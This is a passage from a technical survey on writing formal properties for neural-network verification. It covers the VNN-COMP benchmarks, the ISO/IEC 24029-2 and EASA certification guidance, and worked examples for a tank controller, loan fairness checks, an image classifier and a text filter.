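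Other choices also suggest that convenience shaped the benchmarks. Proposers replaced a tree of networks with a single one, replaced a drone's equations with a small ReLU network, and set tolerances according to what an attack could find. People who also entered a tool in 2026 proposed at least 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks, including seven from the α,β-CROWN team. The entrants then voted on which benchmarks to include. This process favours properties that existing tools can read.

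Entrants who propose benchmarks do not necessarily choose easy ones. The α,β-CROWN team removed images that its own basic method could prove, and it lost points on SoundnessBench, which it had proposed. Another entrant built a benchmark partly from instances that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds. These choices make the competition a better test of algorithms, but they do little to make the properties more useful, because making a robustness query harder does not change the kind of property it checks.

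Ladner and colleagues' plans address some of Johnson's concerns, though they do not answer Johnson directly. They want benchmarks that track progress from year to year, less tuning of tools to particular problems, stricter tests of soundness and, in the longer term, a proof with every unsat answer. They also intend to move entirely to VNN-LIB 2.0 next year. They see its wide adoption as a sign that the community is eager to verify more complex properties, and hope it will lead to more difficult proposals. In the 2026 votes, however, none of the four benchmarks that need the new format won the support of half the entrants.

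## Certification standards and guidance

A benchmark can include any property a verifier can read, but an engineer seeking certification for a product must also show which requirement the property came from, under what operating conditions it holds, and why a proof of it counts as evidence. Standards and regulators' guidance focus on these three points and leave the engineer to write most of the formulas.

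### Four properties and a domain

ISO/IEC (2023) published standard 24029-2 for developers in any industry who use formal methods to assess a network's robustness. The developer models the system, states a requirement mathematically, and then applies a formal method, which gives a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion.

The standard ties robustness to a *domain*, the set of possible inputs, described by attributes of the environment. For a system that captures faces, the attributes might be that a face measures at least 40 by 40 pixels and is more than 70% visible. The standard requires developers to define such attributes clearly and recommends bounding them. But "70% visible" describes the scene, so the developer still has to bridge the embedding gap by translating it into a condition on the pixels. For changes in weather or lighting, the standard suggests "proxy specifications", but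 a proof about a proxy applies to the real change only to the extent that the two match.

The standard calls a domain bounded if it contains finitely many objects, which may confuse readers who come from mathematics. A box of real numbers would not count as bounded because it contains infinitely many points, but the same box would count if it contained only rounded numbers.

The standard defines four properties:

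| Property | Definition | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | how far the output stays the same when the inputs change | Does the class stay the same for every rotation of up to 5 degrees? |
| Sensitivity | how far the output varies when the inputs change | How much can one sensor reading move the estimate? |
| Relevance | the order of importance of the inputs for the output | Does vibration affect the estimate more than temperature does? |
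| Reachability | whether an agent can reach a set of states in a given environment | Can the aircraft leave the taxiway? |

A stability property can be posed as a closed question, such as whether the variation stays under a given threshold, or as an open one, such as what the largest stable domain is. Checking robustness at a fixed radius therefore answers a closed question, whereas computing the safe radius answers an open one. An open question must also specify the shape of the domain, such as a square around the starting point. Without that restriction, the largest domain on which the two-neuron network predicts class 1 is every input with x1 > x2.

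To judge a network by its stability, the developer must state at least the domain, the space of outputs and the expected stability property. The developer must also know beforehand what the output should be, or at least that it should stay similar across the domain. Comparing two networks also requires the same task, domain and objective, so a network that is 90% robust at radius 0.05 should not be ranked above one that is 80% robust at radius 0.1.

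To assess sensitivity and relevance, the developer takes measurements and compares them with what experts expect. Both properties depend heavily on the domain. In the loan network from the section on VNN-LIB, the score was ReLU(income − debt) + 0.5 × years. If debt is 0.2, income can change the score by up to 0.8 and years in the job by up to 0.5, so income is more relevant. If debt is 0.8, income can change the score by only up to 0.2, so years in the job is more relevant.

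According to the standard's note on sensitivity, a more sensitive network is *less* likely to change its outputs when the input changes are informative. That contradicts the standard's definition, so "less" is presumably a mistake for "more". Reachability in the standard differs from the output reachability of Huang and colleagues because it concerns the states of an agent in its environment, so a developer needs a model of the environment as well as the network.

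### Where formal properties enter aircraft development

Engineers developing conventional aircraft software follow a V-shaped process, working down from requirements to code and back up through tests. They can trace each piece of code to a requirement, but they cannot trace a learned weight to one. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) reports that its first joint project on neural networks, in 2020, adapted the V into a W for machine learning. The added strokes cover training the model and verifying it before implementation on the target hardware. EASA calls the assurance work along the W *learning assurance*.

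An EASA concept paper on machine learning includes several verification steps where a property could be used. Learning process verification comes before the trained model is implemented, and inference model verification comes after. A later step verifies the system requirements that engineers have allocated to the machine-learning part. Because implementation can change the arithmetic, the same property may need checking both before and after implementation.

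In the April 2023 report *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA)*, EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace examined how formal methods fit this process. They assign formal methods mainly to verification, to assess stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour. They also use them with statistical techniques to assess data quality. In slides on the project, Collins Aerospace (2023) describes formal methods as "anticipated means of compliance" for certain certification objectives. An applicant would then submit a proof as evidence that the product meets the objective.

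The same slides define robustness as how the system responds to inputs near the boundary of its operating conditions, which differs from the usual meaning in research. Collins compares this with the abnormal-input tests in DO-178C, the established standard for airborne software. If a vibration sensor normally reads between 0 and 10, an abnormal-input test might use a reading of 11. A local robustness property with a radius of 0.5 around a typical reading of 5 covers only readings from 4.5 to 5.5, so an applicant who submits only such properties may not meet the robustness objective.

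### The remaining life of a bearing

ForMuLA's practical case is a network that estimates the remaining useful life of a mechanical bearing in an aircraft. Collins also proposed it as a benchmark for VNN-COMP. *Benchmark* (Kirov and Rollini, 2024) describes the public files, which include the trained networks, example properties in VNN-LIB, test data and the procedures for generating more properties. The three networks take sensor measurements from several successive moments and return the estimate as a single number.

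Ladner and colleagues list three kinds of property for this benchmark. The first column below gives a reconstruction of the engineering requirement behind each. x0 is a window of readings from the test data, f(x0) is the network's estimate for it, and δ, L and U are limits an engineer has to choose.

| Engineering requirement | Property | What the query looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in a few readings must not upset the maintenance plan | if 2 to 16 inputs change by up to 5–40%, the estimate moves by at most δ | an estimate more than δ away from f(x0) |
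| More wear must never lengthen the estimated life | if readings that indicate wear shift upwards by 5–20%, the estimate does not rise | an estimate above f(x0) |
| A badly worn bearing must get a short estimated life | if the inputs lie in given ranges, the estimate lies between L and U | an estimate below L or above U |

**Robustness.** Suppose f(x0) is 200 hours and the maintenance planners can tolerate an error of 20. The query is then whether any estimate falls below 180 or above 220. An estimate that is too high could leave a failing bearing in service, while one that is too low wastes a part, so an engineer could allow a larger error downwards than upwards.

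The competition description does not specify whether the percentages refer to the reading or to the sensor's full scale. For a reading of 2 on a scale from 0 to 100, a change of 10% of the reading gives a range of 1.8 to 2.2, while 10% of full scale gives 0 to 12. The number of perturbed inputs matters as much. If a window holds 40 time steps, a sensor that reads too high throughout changes 40 inputs, and a property that allows at most 16 perturbed inputs does not cover that fault.

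**Monotonicity.** The property concerns a given point x0, so f(x0) is a known number and the query needs only one copy of the network. This suits VNN-LIB 1.0, but the property is weaker than the requirement that more wear never lengthen the estimate. For example, the estimate could fall from 200 to 150 hours when the wear reading rises by 10%, but only to 180 when it rises by 20%. Both values are below 200, so the property holds even though the estimate breaks the requirement. Ruling this out requires comparing two arbitrary runs of the network, as in the loan example.

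The term "monotonicity" can also mislead. *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2024) explains in a footnote that in one place the term describes how an indicator's values change within a time window, not how the estimate depends on the indicator.

**If-then ranges** resemble the ACAS Xu rules and require the most knowledge of bearings, because someone has to decide which readings indicate severe wear and how short the estimate should then be. Wide ranges cover more situations but may include combinations that cannot occur, such as strong vibration in a shaft that is not turning. If a counterexample is one of these impossible combinations, the engineer should tighten the precondition rather than retrain the network.

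The requirements for the estimator apply to every input, but Kirov and colleagues check stability and monotonicity only around points in the test dataset. Their method combines abstract interpretation, which encloses all possible outputs in a larger set, with simulations that search for counterexamples. They leave it to future work to calculate how well these local checks approximate the global properties. Under ISO/IEC 24029-2, a stability criterion must hold across a domain and not just for a set of examples. Each neighbourhood can count as a small domain, but proving stability in many neighbourhoods does not establish it over the bearing's whole operating range.

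A proof for this network also supports a limited kind of approval. EASA describes the remaining-life estimates as input to ground maintenance. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) explains that an operator's authority validates such ground-based algorithms, and that operators can use them in place of scheduled tasks only where safety is not at stake. The paper proposes a different model for engines, whose structure is meant to guarantee monotonicity and a bounded output under stated conditions. The paper uses no solver and makes no certification claim. Ladner and colleagues mention that a remaining-life estimate could also inform pilots during flight, which would presumably require stronger evidence.

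### Status in late 2026

The aviation industry's main standard for machine learning is still unfinished. SAE International and EUROCAE, which both write aviation standards, have been developing it together since 2019 as ARP6983/ED-324. In August 2025 they planned to publish it in June 2026, according to their presentation of the seventh draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). A first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. In early December 2026, the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. The supporting information and worked use cases are due in June 2027.

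The first issue will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before deployment. It will also stop at assurance level C, which excludes functions whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. Two features of the draft affect how an engineer should write properties:

- The unit of assurance is a *machine learning constituent*, which contains one or more models and the data processing they need. A query about an ONNX file alone leaves out any scaling that happens outside the file, so the engineer also has to show that the scaling is correct.
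- The presentation describes safety in terms of "performance at thresholds and error acceptance". A single counterexample refutes a property in VNN-LIB, whereas an approach based on performance may tolerate rare errors. An applicant therefore needs to settle beforehand what a sat answer would mean for approval.

The draft addresses formal methods. Part of an episode of EUROCAE's video series *AI in Aviation* covers their use in the standard. The speakers include Darren Cofer of Collins, a co-author of the bearing paper.

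EASA's own guidance is further along but is not yet binding. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, and took comments until 12 August. EASA is also developing separate formal rules, and has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. In September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA had yet to respond to the public comments and that a second proposal will adapt the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

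The ONNX Safety-Related Profile, which is meant to define a safety-relevant subset of ONNX, still had no announced release date in 2026. Without it, an applicant who proves a property of an ONNX file cannot cite an agreed definition of what the file means. Roy and colleagues stress that any verification task should at least record the ONNX and VNN-LIB versions, which people sometimes omit.

### Formal methods and the AI Act

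The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust and relies on European standards for technical detail. At least one prospective European standard, ISO/IEC 24029-2, is entirely about formal methods. ISO and IEC prepared it in collaboration with the European committee on AI standards, and AI Standards Hub's *BS ISO/IEC 24029-2:2023* (2023) lists a draft with the prefix "BS EN", which marks the British edition of a European standard.

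This does not require anyone to prove robustness formally, because the standard covers how to select and apply formal methods, not which products need them. A standard also does not gain legal weight under the Act just by being adopted in Europe. Developers can presume that following it satisfies the corresponding requirement only after the European Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

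### What an engineer can take from these documents

These documents are most useful before anyone writes a formula. ISO/IEC 24029-2 prompts the developer to state the domain and the expected output, which many robustness papers reduce to a dataset and a radius. ForMuLA connects properties to certification objectives, and the Collins files supply the networks and queries that the regulators' documents lack. The Collins files and EASA's publications are free, while the 23-page ISO/IEC standard costs €130 before tax. Its free official preview contains the definitions and the clause on stability, which may be enough for a first attempt.

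None of the regulators' documents specifies which verifier to use. EASA states that ForMuLA recommends no specific methods or tools. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) makes the broader criticism that EASA sets objectives for developers but has no regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting them. Leaving verifiers out is reasonable, because a standard that takes seven years to write would name outdated ones. But the applicant must then persuade the authority that the chosen verifier is sound, and the wrong answers in the 2026 competition show that soundness cannot be assumed.

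EASA also listed scalability as an open challenge in 2023 and planned to use ForMuLA's results in MLEAP, a research project it had launched in 2022. EASA chose three cases for that project: transcribing air traffic control speech, avoiding drone collisions with ACAS Xu, and inspecting parts from images. Only ACAS Xu has inputs such as distance and speed, which let an engineer turn a requirement directly into inequalities. For speech and images, someone would still have to define which sounds or pictures the requirement covers, even with a faster verifier.

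## Choosing a reference for a given task

Most projects need two or three references, because no single one covers every step from a requirement in plain English to a query that a verifier can answer.

| Source | Year | Kinds of property | Formulas? | Anything to run? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seshia and colleagues | 2018 | ten kinds, including fairness and whole-system safety | for five of the ten | no | leaves similarity between inputs undefined |
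| Liu and colleagues | 2019 | an input set that must lead to an output set | yes | a Julia package, best for learning | comparisons of two runs need a custom network |
| Huang and colleagues | 2018 | local robustness, reachability, intervals, Lipschitz bounds | yes, one with a mistake | no | no file format |
| Meng and colleagues | 2022 | local robustness | one, for a single pair of inputs | no, but it compares 39 works | nothing beyond robustness |
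| Albarghouthi | 2021 | conditions on one or more runs | yes | no | its algorithms accept less than its language |
| Bollig | 2026 | the same, plus "for all, there exists" | yes, seven in one solved exercise | no | no file format |
| Cordeiro and colleagues | 2025 | geometric, hyper- and domain-specific properties | only for local robustness | short code samples | sends readers elsewhere for examples |
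| Roy and colleagues (VNN-LIB 2.0) | 2026 | queries about one or more networks | as query code | parsers, but no verifier | authors must negate by hand |
| Vehicle | 2024 | properties in real units, over whole datasets | as code | yes, with Marabou | runs only one verifier |
| CAISAR | 2025 | properties of one or more networks | as code | yes, with nine tools | reads only part of ONNX |
| Ladner and colleagues (VNN-COMP) | 2026 | mostly robustness, some control and physical limits | mostly in words | yes, 30 benchmarks | seldom justifies the numbers |
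| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | 2023 | stability, sensitivity, relevance, reachability | leaves most to the developer | no | no route to a query |

### An engineer with a small controller

Suppose a network controls the drain of a 2-metre-deep water tank that must never overflow. This is a system-level property in Seshia and colleagues' list, so the engineer first has to work out what the network must do to satisfy it.

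Say that at most 0.1 metres of water flows in per minute and the network decides how much drains out, u. A level of h at the start of a minute becomes at most h + 0.1 − u by the end. The tank therefore cannot overflow if

u ≥ h − 1.9.

The car example by Daggitt and colleagues is the best model for this step.

The network's input is probably not in metres. If it receives x = h/2, the condition becomes u ≥ 2x − 1.9. Vehicle can do this conversion automatically. By hand, the query in VNN-LIB 2.0 is:

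```
(vnnlib-version 2.0)
(declare-network drain
  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-output U real [1]))
(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.0) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
(assert (< U[0] (- (* 2.0 X[0]) 1.9)))
```

If the answer is unsat, the tank never overflows as long as the level starts at or below 2 metres and the inflow stays within its limit.

No source can supply that limit of 0.1 metres, and if a storm doubles the inflow, the proof no longer applies. If the sensor can read 0.02 metres too low, the condition on its reading becomes u ≥ reading − 1.88. ISO/IEC 24029-2 at least prompts the engineer to write such assumptions down. A drain that is always fully open also satisfies the property, so the engineer probably needs another property about keeping water in the tank.

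For practice, Vehicle has a tutorial on the ACAS Xu rule about an intruder straight ahead. The competition files for the ACAS Xu networks are a good way to test a new installation.

### A lender who needs fairness

For a lender, making sure that gender does not affect who gets a loan can mean several things. The catalogue by Seshia and colleagues describes the main ones, and *NNV3*, a MATLAB verification tool described in a September 2026 paper, checks two of them.

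In NNV3, *counterfactual fairness* requires the decision to stay the same when only a person's recorded gender changes. *Individual fairness* also lets the other numerical attributes shift by up to a radius ε. A woman who earns 40,000 must get the same decision as an otherwise identical man who earns 41,000, if that difference is within ε. Because the names vary between tools, a lender should compare the formulas. *FairQuant* (2024), for example, uses "individual fairness" for a property close to NNV3's counterfactual fairness.

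*FairNNV* (Tumlin, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2024) introduces the method. For each person in a sample, the program changes the gender, adds the permitted shifts and calculates every output the network can produce. The *verified fairness score* is the share of people for whom the class provably stays the same.

*NNV3* reports results for two networks that use US census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The small one has hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons, and the medium one has a single hidden layer of 50.

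| Radius ε for the other attributes | Small network: certified | Seconds per person | Medium network: certified | Seconds per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (counterfactual fairness) | 89% | 0.78 | 87% | 0.72 |
| 0.01 | 87% | 0.89 | 86% | 2.64 |
| 0.03 | 81% | 1.40 | 82% | 10.10 |
| 0.05 | 69% | 2.17 | 71% | 21.75 |
| 0.07 | 50% | 3.41 | 50% | 39.73 |
| 0.10 | 22% | 5.53 | 27% | 98.70 |

The counterfactual check doesn't need a verifier. When gender has two recorded values and nothing else changes, each person has only one altered input, and running the network on it shows whether the decision changes. A lender could do this for every past applicant with a short script. Verification becomes useful when the radius is above zero, because each person then has infinitely many possible neighbours.

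It is also unclear whether the remaining 11% and 13% are all unfair decisions. Tumlin and colleagues tested nine networks on three datasets, with accuracies from 74% to 89%. Every network's counterfactual score was within five percentage points of its accuracy, as would be expected if the program compared the new class with the correct answer instead of the network's original answer. The program would then count everyone the network misclassifies regardless of gender as a case of unfairness. The paper and the tool's documentation, VeriVITAL's *Fairness Verification (FairNNV)*, both describe a comparison with the original answer, so the closeness of the scores to the accuracies may be a coincidence. A lender should check the code before quoting a score.

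The sample is also small. The 2024 paper used 100 people per network, and its scores for the same two architectures are also 89% and 87%. With 100 people, a score of 89% is consistent with a true share of about 81% to 94%.

#### Why the score falls as the radius grows

Part of this decline has nothing to do with gender. Suppose a network ignores gender and approves a loan whenever income minus debt exceeds 0.3, with both on scales from 0 to 1. An applicant with an income of 0.70 and a debt of 0.35 gets the loan. At ε = 0.05, the permitted neighbours include someone with an income of 0.65 and a debt of 0.40, who would be refused, so the applicant fails the individual fairness check.

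A simple control is to run the same check without changing the gender. If nearly as many people fail, the score mostly reflects how many people are close to the decision boundary. Neither paper reports this comparison, so the drop from 89% to 22% is weak evidence of gender bias.

The radius also needs to be converted into real units. If the network scales ages from 18 to 78 onto 0 to 1, a radius of 0.05 means three years and 0.10 means six. Someone at the lender has to decide whether applicants six years apart are similar enough to deserve the same decision.

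The running times are also uncertain. Tumlin and colleagues give times of 0.6 seconds for these two networks as totals for all 100 people, whereas NNV3 gives similar figures per person. Depending on which is right, 100 people would take either under two minutes or almost three hours at the longest time in the table, so it is worth timing a few cases first.

#### From past applicants to every applicant

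A local fairness certificate for 100 people does not cover the next applicant. *CertiFair* (2022) and *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) both distinguish local from global fairness, as other work does for robustness. *Fairify* (2022) treats individual fairness as a global property that ordinary local verifiers cannot check.

For a global guarantee, the lender can adapt the two-copy loan query from the section on VNN-LIB. The network gets a fourth input for gender, with values 0 and 1, and two output scores, for approval and rejection. The declarations and the permitted ranges for A stay much the same, and these assertions replace the comparisons:

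```
(assert (and (== B[0] A[0]) (== B[1] A[1]) (== B[2] A[2])))
(assert (and (== A[3] 0.0) (== B[3] 1.0)))
(assert (or (and (> S[0] S[1]) (< T[0] T[1]))
            (and (< S[0] S[1]) (> T[0] T[1]))))
```

S contains the scores for applicant A, and T contains those for applicant B. The last assertion describes the violation, where one applicant gets the loan and the other does not. An unsat result then means that no violation exists for any combination of income, debt and years in the job, except possibly when scores tie exactly. For the 2026 competition, PyRAT's developers added support for queries with several networks, so the lender wouldn't have to merge the copies of the network by hand.

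If the answer is sat, the lender knows that unfair cases exist but not how common they are. FairQuant calculates the percentage of the input domain where decisions are provably fair. That percentage can differ from the share of real applicants whose decisions are provably fair, because applicants are not spread evenly over the domain.

#### Why group fairness is a separate task

None of these checks compares approval rates. Suppose 60% of male applicants and 40% of female applicants have an income above 0.5, and a network ignores gender and approves exactly those applicants. Every applicant passes the counterfactual check, but the network approves men at one and a half times the rate of women.

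Whether a network approves two groups at equal rates depends on who applies, so it can't be determined from the network's weights alone. *Provable Fairness for Neural Network Models using Formal Verification* (2022) calculates which regions of the input space lead to approval for each group, then uses the probability distribution of each group's data to compare their approval rates. Equality of opportunity, another definition of group fairness, compares approval rates only among people who deserve approval, so checking it also requires knowing the right decisions. NNV3 cannot check group fairness yet, but its developers list it as future work.

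An experiment by Tumlin and colleagues shows that group measures and individual certificates can move in opposite directions. They retrained three census networks with a method that penalises a network when a second network can guess a person's gender from its predictions. All three group measures improved on all three networks. For the smallest network, the ratio between women's and men's rates of favourable outcomes improved by 0.148. But the verified scores for individual fairness generally fell. Tumlin and colleagues suspect that the retraining fixed the bias only on inputs that resemble the training data. Alternatively, it may have moved more people close to the decision boundary. The control described above could test this second explanation.

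No source covers how to choose between these definitions. The choice depends on the law and the lender's policy. The lender also has to decide what it means to change only the gender. If the application form has a field for "husband" or "wife", changing the gender alone produces an inconsistent record, such as a woman listed as a husband. Removing gender from the inputs guarantees a perfect counterfactual score, but the network's output may still depend on gender through other fields that correlate with it.

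To try the method, a lender needs a trained classifier in ONNX format and a copy of NNV with the fairness module. VeriVITAL has a tutorial that uses financial datasets.

### A team with an image classifier

A bottling plant might use a network to sort photographs of bottles into "intact" and "cracked", and the result must not change with the lighting. ISO/IEC 24029-2 is a good place to start because it requires the team to describe the conditions the network must work in, such as the range of lamp brightness.

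The team can then base the radius on a measurement. They photograph the same bottles under normal lighting and under the brightest and dimmest lighting, then compare the pixels. Suppose the pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, differ by up to 0.08 from those in the normal photograph.

Liu and colleagues can help the team choose the shape of the input set. If all pixels change by the same amount, the team can use the extra linear layer described in the section on verification algorithms, with a single input between −0.08 and 0.08. A pixel at 0.97 could then reach 1.05, which is above the maximum pixel value, so the added layers should also limit each value to at most 1. This takes one ReLU per pixel, since min(z, 1) = 1 − ReLU(1 − z), and a second ReLU can keep values from falling below zero. If the light changes unevenly across the picture, the team needs a box instead.

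The team can choose among the four definitions that Casadio and colleagues compare for the output condition. Classification robustness fits best here because the sorting machine acts on the class.

When a task involves thousands of photographs, it makes sense to generate the queries with Vehicle or CAISAR. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (2024) explains that even specifications for toy networks have an extremely large number of variables, and presents the algorithm Vehicle uses to compile them efficiently. A team with a large network may still have to export the queries to another verifier.

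NNV3 has a probabilistic mode for networks too large for any exact or approximate method. On a small version of the object detector YOLO, it returned unsat for three properties in about two minutes each. These answers are not proofs, because the program runs the network on thousands of sampled inputs and builds a set that should contain its outputs. With 99.9% confidence, a new input from the same distribution has at least a 99.9% chance of producing an output inside that set. This may be good enough for random changes in lighting, but an attacker would look for the rare inputs whose outputs fall outside the set.

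The plant may also want to compress the network so that it runs on the camera. NNV3 can check whether small changes to the weights could change the predicted class. On a network for handwritten digits, it verified 69 of 100 images for changes to one layer about as large as those from 8-bit rounding, while an earlier method verified 13. The check does not model the rounded arithmetic that a compressed network uses.

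No source defines a cracked bottle. The proofs cover only the photographed bottles in different light, so the team still needs ordinary tests on new bottles and should report the results next to the proofs.

### A team with a text filter

Ladner and colleagues describe the safeNLP benchmark, which is based on the problem of building a filter that recognises every message in which a user asks a chatbot whether it is human. Its proposers were responding to EU rules that require chatbots to disclose that they are not human when asked.

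The team can reuse the benchmark's pipeline with its own sentences. Each part is separate, so the team can replace the rewording method, the language model that produces the vectors or the training method without changing the rest. The final query needs only 60 bounds to define a box in 30 dimensions and one comparison to express the violation, which occurs when "asks whether the chatbot is human" does not get the higher score.

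No source covers how to describe all the sentences that have a given meaning. The team can at least measure how many the boxes miss by asking people to write new versions of the question and counting how many fall inside a verified box. If 12 out of 200 do, the proofs cover about 6% of such messages, and the team would need to test the filter on the rest. The team should also check that no box contains similar messages with a different meaning, such as "Are your support staff human?"

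The team should also record which version of the language model produced the vectors, because an update can move every sentence to a new position. The old boxes then no longer describe the sentences users send.

### Common mistakes and how to detect them

Four mistakes can make a verifier's answer worthless even when the verifier works perfectly:

- **No input satisfies the precondition.** Someone swaps the limits in the tank query, so that x must be at least 1 and at most 0, and every network passes.
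- **The query lacks a negation.** The tank query contains ≥ instead of <, so the verifier searches for cases where the drain works properly and presents one as a counterexample.
- **The radius is too small to matter.** An ordinary digital image stores each colour value in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004, so a radius of 0.001 contains no stored image except the original.
- **The property describes the encoding and not the thing encoded.** A network has separate inputs for "male" and "female", and the query changes only one of them, which describes an applicant who is both or neither.

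Hardware engineers have long known that properties can hold vacuously. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) cites an industrial report that typically 20% of specifications pass vacuously during the first verification runs on a new design. In that report, these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, its specification or the description of its environment. There seems to be no comparable figure for neural networks.

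Tools for other kinds of systems can detect such problems automatically. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) describes a check that replaces one condition at a time with "false" and tests whether the requirement still follows. In one example, the condition that a speed exceeds 100 had no effect, because the requirement also accepted any speed above 80.

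A similar check works for VNN-LIB files. The user deletes the assertion about the outputs and runs the query again. If the answer is still unsat, no input satisfies the precondition. If the user instead deletes an input limit and the answer is still unsat, the property holds even without that limit.

Another test uses two toy networks whose answers are obvious. For the tank, one network always drains 0.3 metres and the other never drains anything. The correct query returns unsat for the first and sat for the second. With the swapped limits, the query also returns unsat for the network that never drains. With the missing negation, it returns sat for the network that always drains. The test exposes both mistakes before anyone runs the query on the real network. It is especially useful for a missing negation, because that query returns unsat for a network that violates the property on every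 input, making the network appear to be verified.

The type rules in VNN-LIB 2.0 reject mismatched numeric types, indices outside the declared shape, and comparisons without any variables, such as `(<= 0.0 1.0)`. They don't catch swapped limits or missing negations, because the resulting query is still valid even though it specifies the wrong property.

A type checker can't detect a faulty encoding or a radius that is too small, because both depend on what the numbers mean. The specification's author has to convert the radius back into years, metres or grey levels and ask whether anyone would care about a change of that size. It also helps to decode a few inputs from the permitted region, even when the property holds, and show them to someone who knows the subject, such as a loan officer, who would notice an applicant recorded as both female and a husband.
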